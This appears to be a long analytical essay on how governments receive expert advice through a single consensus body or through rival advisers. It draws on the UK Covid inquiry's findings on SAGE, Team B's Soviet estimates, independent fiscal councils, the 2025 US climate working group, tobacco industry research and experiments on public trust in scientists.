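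In reply to the evaluation, IMF staff (2011) pointed to new work on the links between finance and the wider economy, and to a new exercise for spotting risks early. They wanted this work to lead to frank discussion, at least in private if not in public. If the IMF publicly announces that a country's banks are weak, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause the collapse it feared. But outsiders cannot check a private warning, or find out whether the IMF failed to give one.

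A separate evaluation later in 2011 examined the IMF's research. Duck of Minerva's *Groupthink at the IMF?* (2011) reports that academics and national officials thought this research tended to reach predetermined conclusions. If they are right, the research is a poor check on the IMF's prevailing view, but even a mistaken belief that it is biased gives governments that hold it less reason to trust sound IMF research.

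### How SAGE reached a single view

SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group, meets only in emergencies. It met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed. Its approach follows a 2010 review of the response to swine flu, in which Deirdre Hine recommended giving ministers "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, describes how this worked in the pandemic. Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The usual process had five steps:

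1. Officials sent questions to SAGE or one of its subgroups. The scientists could also raise subjects themselves.
2. Specialists discussed the evidence in subgroups. In the modelling group, teams from several universities compared their results and challenged each other's work.
3. SAGE's participants, who came from different disciplines, debated the findings. Officials could attend as observers and ask questions.
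4. SAGE's secretariat wrote minutes that stated the group's overall view, and the two chairs, Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty, approved them.
5. Vallance and Whitty briefed the prime minister and other ministers.

Rival teams therefore did challenge each other, but the minutes gave ministers little sign of it. The minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally stated how confident the group was. Suppose eight of ten modellers expect hospitals to cope over the next month, and two expect them to run out of beds. "Hospitals will probably cope" is a fair summary of the group's view, but a minister who would prepare for even a small chance of disaster needs to know what the other two expect, and might do nothing without that information.

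Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who took part in the modelling group, told the inquiry that presenting a single view gives ministers too few options and so steers policy in one direction. Jonathan Van-Tam, then deputy chief medical officer for England, thought presenting several opinions was worse, because a prime minister would ask which one to believe and end up relying on one adviser's judgement instead of a view that many experts had tested. Boris Johnson, the prime minister at the time, might well have needed experts to weigh the opinions for him. Vallance wrote in July 2020 that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times".

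Whitty acknowledged that the minutes could hide disagreement, but said ministers also learned about the range of opinion from briefings and from officials who had watched the debate. Hallett was not sure that these officials felt able to challenge the minutes. One of the modelling group's chairs estimated reaching a consensus delayed advice by two days at most. Hallett concluded that the method had worked on balance, but that future minutes should state the group's confidence, explain the main uncertainties and give ministers several options.

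### How far the British reports conflict

In October 2021 two House of Commons committees published *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date*, a joint report on the first part of the pandemic. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024) examined Britain's preparations before the pandemic. The 2025 report on SAGE also covered governments' decisions during the pandemic.

| Report | Period | Criticism of the advice | Main remedy for advice |
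|---|---|---|---|
| **Parliamentary committees, October 2021** | The pandemic so far, especially early 2020 | "A degree of groupthink" among scientists and ministers | More disciplines and more experts from abroad |
| **Hallett's first report, July 2024** | The years before the pandemic | Too little freedom to dissent, too little outside challenge, and groupthink | Outside red teams, and advisers free to choose some of their subjects |
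| **Hallett's second report, November 2025** | January 2020 to early 2022 | Narrow recruitment, missing minority views and late publication | No fundamental change to SAGE, but a register of experts with open applications |

Hallett's first report contains the strongest criticism of the advisory system. It describes advisers who lacked freedom because officials largely decided what the expert committees discussed, not because of the kind of fear that the IMF's evaluators found. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the committee for new respiratory viruses, said that its agendas were so full of set tasks that members had no time to consider the unexpected, including viruses other than influenza. The chair of the vaccine committee could not recall the health department ever asking it to plan for other kinds of pandemic. Whitty said it would have been very surprising if, between emergencies, a scientific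 committee had proposed something as drastic as a lockdown, unless a senior politician had asked about it.

The experts needed time and permission to choose their own questions more than they needed protection, so laws that protect dissenters would not have solved this problem. Whitty suggested that committees spend about 80% of their time on the government's questions and 20% on others. Hallett agreed, although Van-Tam had argued that a government committee should confine itself to its brief.

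Hallett identified three mistaken beliefs shared by officials in all four nations of the United Kingdom: that the country was well prepared, that planning for influenza would be enough for any pandemic, and that there was little need to study measures such as lockdowns in advance. Public Health England, the agency for protecting people from infectious disease, had never planned for more than a few hundred cases of a dangerous new disease. Outside opinion did not correct these beliefs, and a 2019 international index of readiness for epidemics ranked the United Kingdom second in the world.

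Many witnesses, including Whitty and the former prime minister David Cameron, blamed groupthink. Jenny Harries, who headed Public Health England's successor, and Claas Kirchhelle, one of the inquiry's expert witnesses, rejected this explanation. Hallett accepted that groupthink was partly responsible, but noted that the word alone only describes an outcome. Groupthink is also a convenient explanation for a witness who helped run the system, because it spreads the blame over everyone.

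Hallett's two reports conflict much less than their headlines suggest. The first mainly covers years when ministers had time to hear scientists disagree, and in it Hallett urges ministers to ask advisers to "tell me about the debate". Whitty had told the inquiry that it would not be helpful for ministers to choose between competing scientific views "in the heat of an emergency". Hallett accepted that this might be true, but replied that ministers could examine the options beforehand. In the second report, Hallett applied the more lenient standard to an actual emergency.

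The second report and the parliamentary one disagree more, because both cover early 2020. The committees criticised Britain's initial gradual approach and saw the agreement between ministers and scientists on it as a sign of groupthink. Hallett praised SAGE's advice throughout the pandemic and put more of the blame for the delay on governments, describing February 2020 as a "lost month". Yet some evidence in the second report supports the committees. John Edmunds, a leading modeller, said the modelling group was slow to study lockdowns in detail in early March because it was not clear that they were politically acceptable. If advisers leave out an option because they expect ministers to reject it, ministers may think the scientists have considered it and found it unnecessary.

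The choice of experts may have made such gaps harder to notice. Vallance acknowledged a tendency to appoint scientists whom officials already knew. Leon Danon, another modeller, told the inquiry that two London institutions dominated the modelling group and that this made its early advice less robust. Recruiting more widely would help most if the newcomers used different methods or data. An open register makes such people easier to find but does not ensure that anyone will choose them.

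### Narrower and wider channels

Scotland and Wales set up their own advisory groups, partly to adapt SAGE's work to local conditions. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, wanted a Scottish group because Scottish ministers could not question SAGE's scientists directly. Both groups relied heavily on SAGE's evidence, especially at first, so they were not fully independent rivals.

Northern Ireland had the narrowest channel. Scientific advice reached its cabinet only through the health department, whose chief medical officer also had policy and management duties. The department's chief scientific adviser was on sick leave from 12 February to 23 March 2020 and did not set up a local advisory group until 27 April. Hallett found that "very few, if any" people were in a position to offer informed challenge. The report recommends making the chief medical officer independent of the department.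 Northern Ireland's slow start also had other causes, including poor coordination between departments, so the case does not show how much difference another adviser would have made.

The country as a whole had a bigger gap in economic advice. SAGE's remit did not cover the economic effects of the virus or of restrictions, and the government set up no equivalent body of economists. Ministers relied mainly on the Treasury, which had no ready-made model of a pandemic and did not think it could estimate the total cost of a lockdown. The public could eventually read the scientific arguments but not the economic advice, which the government did not publish. People could therefore easily have thought that science alone had decided policy.

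More channels did not always help. The Cabinet Office and 10 Downing Street had their own behavioural specialists alongside SAGE's behavioural group. Hallett found that this sometimes led to fragmented advice, made it unclear who was responsible and caused tension between the teams. One example concerned "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would soon tire of restrictions. In Krishna and Morgan's model, a second adviser is useful because the advisers can answer each other, but nobody had arranged for these teams to do so.

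### Did governments shut out critics of lockdowns?

Hallett's inquiry has drawn criticism from scientists who opposed lockdowns. Carl Heneghan, a professor of evidence-based medicine at Oxford, and the epidemiologist Tom Jefferson have long argued that official advice relied too much on models and too little on tests of whether restrictions worked. They think the inquiry largely took the need for lockdowns for granted.

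In the United States, the political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee make a broader version of this argument in *In Covid's Wake* (2025). They point out that several pre-pandemic plans had expressed doubts about the value of such measures, and argue that governments and universities later treated people who shared those doubts as irresponsible. In October 2020, for example, three scientists proposed in the Great Barrington Declaration that governments protect vulnerable people and let others live normally. Francis Collins, then head of the National Institutes of Health, privately called for a "quick and devastating" published rebuttal. Scientists may hesitate to disagree with the head of an agency that funds much of their field, even though publishing a rebuttal is not censorship.

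Macedo and Lee also found that American states with stricter rules did not have clearly lower Covid death rates before vaccines arrived. This comparison doesn't show whether the rules worked, because states with severe outbreaks had more reason to impose strict rules. The rules could have saved lives even if death rates ended up similar. But the uncertainty supports their main complaint that experts should have debated the question more openly at the time.

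In Britain, critics of lockdowns did reach the prime minister. Hallett reports that officials invited Heneghan to discussions as early as April 2020. On 20 September, Johnson held a meeting to hear from "dissenting scientists", including Heneghan, and from Anders Tegnell, the epidemiologist behind Sweden's milder policy. Heneghan kept talking to Johnson and his advisers until 1 November. A fairer complaint is that these conversations happened outside the formal system. SAGE's minutes did not record minority views, so the public could not see how the official scientists answered their critics.

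Some restrictions on dissent came from companies. In November 2020 Facebook labelled an article by Heneghan and Jefferson about a Danish mask trial as false information. In the trial, 1.8% of people advised to wear masks caught the virus, compared with 2.1% of the others. The difference could easily have been due to chance, as the article said, but for the same reason the trial could not rule out a useful benefit. Readers would have learned more from that explanation than from a warning label.

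Heneghan also showed how outside critics can be useful. When the government announced a second lockdown for England on 31 October, it showed a scenario in which deaths reached 4,000 a day. Heneghan pointed out that the scenario was out of date and already implied far more deaths than were occurring. According to Hallett, ministers and the media often treated such scenarios as predictions, although scientists had not intended them that way. Heneghan's criticism did not show that the lockdown was unnecessary, and in January 2021 more than 1,000 people a day were dying.

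### Would open dispute have delayed action?

Those who prefer a single view worry that a visible dispute gives hesitant ministers an excuse to wait. The events of September 2020 seem to support this concern. The day after Johnson heard from the dissenters, SAGE advised the government to consider an immediate short lockdown. Johnson chose milder measures, and England's second lockdown did not begin until 5 November. But he was also worried about the economy and faced opposition within his own party, so his meeting with the dissenters may have made little difference.

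On 14 March 2020, by contrast, more than 200 scientists signed a public letter calling for tougher measures than the government's, and the first lockdown came nine days later. Dissent can therefore speed up action that officials are too cautious to take, or slow down action they favour. A rule that hides disagreement would prevent both effects. Delay can do great harm. Hallett's second report includes an estimate that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. That figure comes from a model, so people who distrust the models used in 2020 are unlikely to accept it.

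Secrecy made the early dispute harder to resolve. SAGE did not publish its first papers until 20 March 2020, and the minutes of its earlier meetings did not appear until 29 May. By then David King, a former chief scientific adviser, had set up a rival group called Independent SAGE. One of its members said the group was created mainly because of the secrecy around SAGE. Hallett recommends that governments publish scientific and economic advice as early as possible. Whitty supported publication but warned that naming scientists can expose them and their families to threats, which may lead good scientists to refuse to advise.

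### Why inquiries may exaggerate the dangers of consensus

Governments usually set up inquiries after something has gone wrong, so these cases, like Lysenko's, cannot show how often advice from a single channel fails. If governments handled 100 emergencies, 80 with one consensus body and 20 with rival advisers, and a quarter of each group went badly, consensus bodies would account for 20 of the 25 failures. Someone who studied only the failures might blame consensus, even though both arrangements failed at the same rate.

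Investigators also know what happened next, so the warnings that came true stand out and the many that proved wrong are easy to forget. The IMF's evaluators tried to allow for this by asking whether its economists had identified the main risks, not whether they had predicted the crisis. But deciding which risks were the main ones still depends on knowing which turned out to matter. An institution that warned about every possible danger would have met this standard, even though governments would soon have stopped listening to it.

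Advice from a single channel seldom prompts its own inquiry when it succeeds. In December 2020 Britain's vaccine committee advised giving as many people as possible a first dose of Covid vaccine before starting second doses. The four chief medical officers then extended the gap between doses to as much as twelve weeks. Pfizer pointed out that its trial had mainly tested a gap of three weeks, and the British Medical Association later asked for a limit of six weeks. The decision protected many more people sooner, and later studies found that a longer gap generally produced a stronger immune response. A single committee had given clear advice on thin evidence, over the objections of outside experts. If the decision had turned out badly, an inquiry could have treated those same facts as evidence of groupthink.

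## Rival advisers set up on purpose

Hallett's proposal for red teams can work only if a government can create useful rivals for its own advisers. Governments have tried this several times, and the results depended heavily on who chose the rivals and what they had to argue.

### Multiple advocacy

Government departments often disagree, but they may settle their differences privately and send the leader a single recommendation. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the political scientist George (1972) argued that American presidents should hear these disagreements instead. He had studied decisions about intervention and escalation abroad, and identified nine ways the advice had gone wrong.

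George's system, multiple advocacy, needs an advocate for every serious option. The advocates need comparable resources, including information, staff, debating skill and access to the president, because otherwise the strongest department wins whatever the merits of its case. They also need enough time to argue. An honest broker, or "custodian", has to notice when an option has no advocate and help the weaker side. George gave this job to the president's national security adviser, who would then have to stop recommending policies, defending them in public and carrying them out.

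A White House that insists on hearing options can raise questions that departments prefer to avoid. A note in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* describes how Richard Nixon came to renounce biological weapons. Hardly anyone outside the Army's specialist branch was keen to keep them. But neither the secretary of defense nor the secretary of state proposed giving them up, because doing so would have lost them political goodwill. The question therefore reached the president only after the White House ordered a formal study.

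Destler (1972), in *Comment*, objected that George defined the custodian's role carefully but said very little about how the custodian would get enough power to perform it. A broker who never gives advice may have little influence over a defence secretary who does. George recognised that crises make multiple advocacy more necessary but also harder, since they leave little time for debate.

Moens's *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian* tested the idea on four foreign policy issues from the first two years of Jimmy Carter's presidency, including the fall of the Shah of Iran. The cases supported the basic principles, but the system did not produce several options when the advisers already agreed. A custodian could then help by joining the debate, which George had advised against. A later review, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), found that such practices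 had helped uncover avoidable errors but that presidents had applied them unevenly, which makes it hard to say how much the practices improved decisions.

### Team B

In the mid-1970s, American intelligence agencies had a poor record of forecasting how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build. These figures come from CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*:

| Year of estimate | Forecast of Soviet launchers | Actual number |
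|---|---|---|
| **1963** | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| **1964** | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| **1965** | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |

Dissent within the system had not corrected the underestimate. The Air Force, which usually gave higher figures, expected only 600 to 900 launchers when it dissented from the 1964 estimate. A few years earlier, the agencies had greatly overestimated the Soviet force.

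The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed the estimates were still too low. In August 1975 it proposed a "competitive analysis". William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put it off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976. Three outside panels, known as Team B, then examined the data that the agencies' own analysts were using for that year's estimate. Two of the panels studied technical questions, including the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied what the Soviet leaders wanted.

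The third panel's report, Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), openly says that the organisers picked analysts "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agencies did. The panel's task was to decide whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more threatening than the official estimates suggested. It had twelve weeks, which its members admitted was not enough.

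They concluded that they could. They argued that official analysts had wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, and that those leaders believed they could fight and win one. They thought the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983. They also forecast that the Soviet Union would have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The actual number that year was about 235.

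Soviet records that became available decades later allow a better check. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses the papers of a senior Soviet defence official to compare American estimates with Soviet missile test results. A missile's accuracy is usually measured by the radius within which half of its warheads land, so a smaller number means better accuracy. The last column below shows how often a warhead would land within 300 metres of its target, assuming misses follow a bell-shaped distribution in every direction.

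| First Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads | Radius | Lands within 300 m |
|---|---|---|
| **Official American estimate, 1974** | 470 m | 25% |
| **Official American estimates after Team B** | About 400 m | 32% |
| **Soviet records** | 650–700 m | 12–14% |

The official analysts had already overestimated the Soviet missiles' accuracy, and after Team B challenged them, their estimates moved slightly further from the truth. American analysts later overestimated the next generation of missiles too. In 1981 they reported that a Soviet attack with two warheads per silo could destroy 75–80% of America's Minuteman missiles. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached that capability in 1991.

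Team B's claim about Soviet intentions is harder to check. Pipes (1986) defended the exercise in *Team B*, arguing that American scientists had made a dogma of their belief that nuclear weapons could only deter and had shut out anyone who disagreed. He pointed out that Soviet military journals openly discussed how to win a nuclear war. But officers in any country may plan to win a war that their government hopes to avoid. Podvig found that Soviet spending in the 1970s went mainly on helping missiles survive an attack, and he found nothing in the documents to suggest that a first strike was the aim. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, who judged that virtually all of the panel's criticisms had proved wrong.

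### Why Team B failed as a contest

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the exercise in 1978, before most of this was known. Its report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), supported the use of outside critics but found that the choice of members had decided the third panel's conclusion in advance. The agencies had also sent fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. The committee thought the two technical panels had gone much better, with real give-and-take. Even so, the official estimates got worse on missile accuracy, one of the subjects those panels covered.

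The committee did not try to judge whose estimates were right. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is true. He also complained that the agencies had long confined dissent to "little footnotes". Senator Gary Hart replied, in effect, that departments already had the right to dissent and often used it, and called the exercise camouflage for political pressure. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan saw nothing wrong with a one-sided panel, since its purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been too low. He argued that in 1962 it would have made just as much sense to appoint people who had doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

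Moynihan's argument works only if the organisers already know which way the experts are wrong. The agencies had underestimated the number of missiles in the 1960s, but in 1976 they were overestimating the missiles' accuracy, and no panel had the job of arguing this. George's system would have required an advocate for that view, and so would Dewatripont and Tirole's model, in which hiring partisans works because there is one on each side. The agencies could not act as that advocate, because their analysts held a wide range of opinions and were trying to agree on one estimate. The contest also lacked an honest broker, since the board that proposed it already thought the estimates were too low and its members helped to choose the panels.

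### Independent fiscal councils

Budget forecasts are a better subject for deliberate rivalry because everyone learns the result within a few years. Finance ministries have a reason to be optimistic, since high expected revenue makes spending plans look affordable. In 24 countries, official forecasts overestimated the budget balance by an average of 0.28% of GDP one year ahead, 0.93% two years ahead and 1.90% three years ahead. In a country with a GDP of €500 billion, the three-year error would be a shortfall of €9.5 billion against the forecast. The average three-year error was 2.4% of GDP in the 17 European countries, although part of it reflects the 2008 financial crisis.

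Many governments have responded by setting up independent fiscal councils. Some councils check the finance ministry's forecasts, while others, such as Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, write the official forecast. The second kind may replace a biased forecaster without adding a rival, so its success would be stronger evidence for the value of independence than for the value of competition. Chile uses panels of outside experts to estimate the economy's underlying growth and the long-run price of copper, its main export, and averages their answers.

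In *Independent Fiscal Councils* (2018), Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues found tentative evidence that countries with fiscal councils have more accurate and possibly less optimistic forecasts. Within the euro area, forecasts were also less optimistic in countries where an independent institution provided them.

These comparisons may exaggerate what councils achieve, because careful governments are more likely to set up councils. Suppose ten careful governments overestimate their budget balance by 0.5% of GDP and ten careless ones by 1.5%. Eight of the careful governments and two of the careless ones set up councils, which have no effect. The average error is then 0.7% of GDP in countries with a council and 1.3% in those without one, so the councils appear to cut the error almost in half.

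Comparing each country with its own past removes lasting differences of this kind, but a government may create a council just when it has decided to be more careful. Rules imposed from outside reduce this problem because they also bind reluctant governments. In 2013 the European Union began requiring euro-area governments to base their budgets on economic forecasts that independent bodies had produced or endorsed. But Europe was then recovering from a severe crisis, so forecast errors would probably have shrunk anyway.

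Comparing official forecasts with private ones avoids some of these difficulties, since both are for the same economy. Private forecasters have been less optimistic than official ones about growth and budget balances one and two years ahead, and much more willing to predict that a euro-area government would exceed the European Union's deficit limit of 3% of GDP. A parliament could detect some of the optimism before approving a budget by comparing the ministry's forecast with several private ones. This costs very little and does not depend on choosing the right members for a council.

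### The climate working group of 2025

In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers known for criticising mainstream climate science to review the effects of greenhouse gases. According to the Los Angeles Times (2026), he did so shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists who were preparing the next National Climate Assessment, the government's main report on the subject. The five published their review that July and questioned how serious global warming would be. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then used it to support a proposal to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, the legal basis for many federal climate rules.

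One of the five, the physicist Steven Koonin, had suggested a much fairer contest in 2017. A red team would criticise an official climate assessment, a blue team would reply, and a commission would moderate and publish several further rounds. The 2025 group had no blue team or moderator. The government had also dismissed the assessment's authors, who were the most natural people to defend it.

Within about six weeks, more than 85 outside scientists published an uninvited joint review of over 400 pages. They accused the group of selecting evidence and misrepresenting research, and judged its report unfit to guide policy. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government but are independent of it, paid for their own rapid study and concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had since become stronger. Freedom of expression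 thus allowed outside experts to supply the opposing side that the government had left out, although the government did not have to answer them. Wright dissolved the group in early September.

Two organisations sued over how the department had formed the group. One of them, the Environmental Defense Fund (2025), argued that the government could consult outside scientists if it followed the rules Congress had set. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, such committees generally must meet in public and include a fair balance of views. The group met at least 18 times in secret, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*.

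The government first claimed that the group was exempt, but the judge rejected this in September. According to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*, the Justice Department then stopped contesting the violation, and the judge ordered the Energy Department to hand over the group's records. The final judgment came on 30 January 2026. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the court declared that the law had applied to the group, but dismissed the EPA from the case because it found no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the law.

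The ruling concerned how the department set up the group, not whether its report was right. A balanced committee that met in public could still have been wrong, but its members would have had to answer objections before the EPA relied on their work, when corrections could have helped most.

### Manufactured doubt

Companies can stage a scientific dispute too. In the early 1950s, researchers were finding more and more evidence that smoking caused cancer. Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies* describes how the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton advised cigarette companies to say that more research was needed rather than deny these findings. On the firm's advice, they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which looked for other causes of cancer instead of investigating cigarettes.

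Such research can be honest. Asbestos, for example, does cause lung cancer, and a good study of it is useful. The companies gained because each new cause made the link with smoking seem less certain to the public, even though a disease can have several causes. True results were enough to mislead people, as in Weatherall and colleagues' model of a propagandist.

The tobacco industry used similar methods again from the 1970s, when researchers began to study the dangers of passive smoking. The European Environment Agency points out that sponsoring, publishing and criticising research all cost money, which gives industry an advantage over other interest groups. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Someone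 who counted all 106 reviews would have thought that more than a third of the experts saw no danger, but the share falls to 13% without the reviews linked to the industry.

This history suggests asking who chose any rival expert, who pays them, and whether anyone will score both sides by the same standard.

| Rival | Who chose it | Who paid | Did anyone score both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team B** | Officials, with help from a board that thought the estimates too low | The government | Not at the time |
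| **Fiscal councils** | Usually the government or parliament | Usually taxpayers | Yes, when the budget figures arrived |
| **Climate working group** | The energy secretary | The government | No agreed test |
| **Tobacco research committee** | Cigarette companies | Cigarette companies | No agreed test |

A rival adviser can still be right even if there are doubts about who funds or chose them. Almost every expert takes money from someone, and most climate scientists depend on public grants. It matters more whether the funder wants a particular conclusion and can stop paying if it gets a different one. A minister may also reasonably choose critics personally, as long as someone with different views chooses the people who reply.

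Scoring is probably the hardest of these conditions to fake. Even when advice itself cannot be scored, the forecasts behind it often can be. Team B's report forecast bomber production, which anyone with access to later intelligence could check. A government could ask climate scientists and their critics for probabilities about temperatures and sea levels over the next ten years. Tobacco companies could have stated in advance what cancer rates they expected among smokers and non-smokers if cigarettes were harmless. A decision-maker has little reason to treat experts as serious rivals if they refuse to make any forecast that could count against them.

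### How people respond to open disagreement

Even a fair debate is useful only if its audience can learn from it. Most of the evidence about political leaders comes from individual cases and from people who worked with them. Destler quotes Theodore Sorensen, an adviser to President Kennedy, who observed that a president choosing between conflicting advice is also choosing between advisers, and so hesitates to overrule a cabinet member who has publicly committed to a position. If Sorensen was right, an open debate may make it harder for a leader to accept the better argument, because the losing side has more prestige at stake.

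Moynihan wrote in 1978 that Team B's view of Soviet intentions had gone from "heresy to respectability" in about a year. It is hard to know how much the panel contributed to this change, since the Soviet Union was visibly adding warheads and someone had leaked the panel's conclusions to newspapers. The Senate committee rejected a press report that Team B had completely reversed the official estimate. Still, the view's rapid acceptance shows that policymakers can be won over by a rival team's inaccurate claims long before anyone can check them.

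The experimental evidence about the public is better. *Learning from and about scientists* describes a survey experiment with 2,545 people, some of whom learned how widely climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This strengthened their own belief that humans are the cause, and up to about 40% of the effect came from a higher opinion of the scientists, especially their skill. People apparently treat agreement as a sign of competence. Treating disagreement as a sign of incompetence would be unfair to scientists who disagree because a question is hard, and would give any group of experts a reason to hide its disputes.

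Experts who admit uncertainty do not always lose trust. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, examined how the response varies with what people already believe. When scientists say they are unsure, people who already agree with the evidence may trust them less, while people who doubt it may trust them more. These reactions can cancel out in a mixed audience, which may partly explain why earlier studies disagreed on whether admitting uncertainty raises trust, lowers it or has no effect.

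People are not very good at judging how credible a critic is. When a news story quotes someone who disputes a scientist's claim, readers trust the scientist more if the critic has no relevant expertise, but even a critic with weak credentials can change what they believe. In experiments, students were less swayed by critics who had a conflict of interest, but other participants largely ignored the conflict. So requiring experts to declare who pays them may help officials and journalists more than the public.

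Scientists earn more trust from people whose politics conflict with a recommendation when they present it as one option and acknowledge the limits of their own field than when they claim that science proves it right. An epidemiologist could therefore estimate how many infections closing schools would prevent, and leave ministers to weigh that against the lost schooling.
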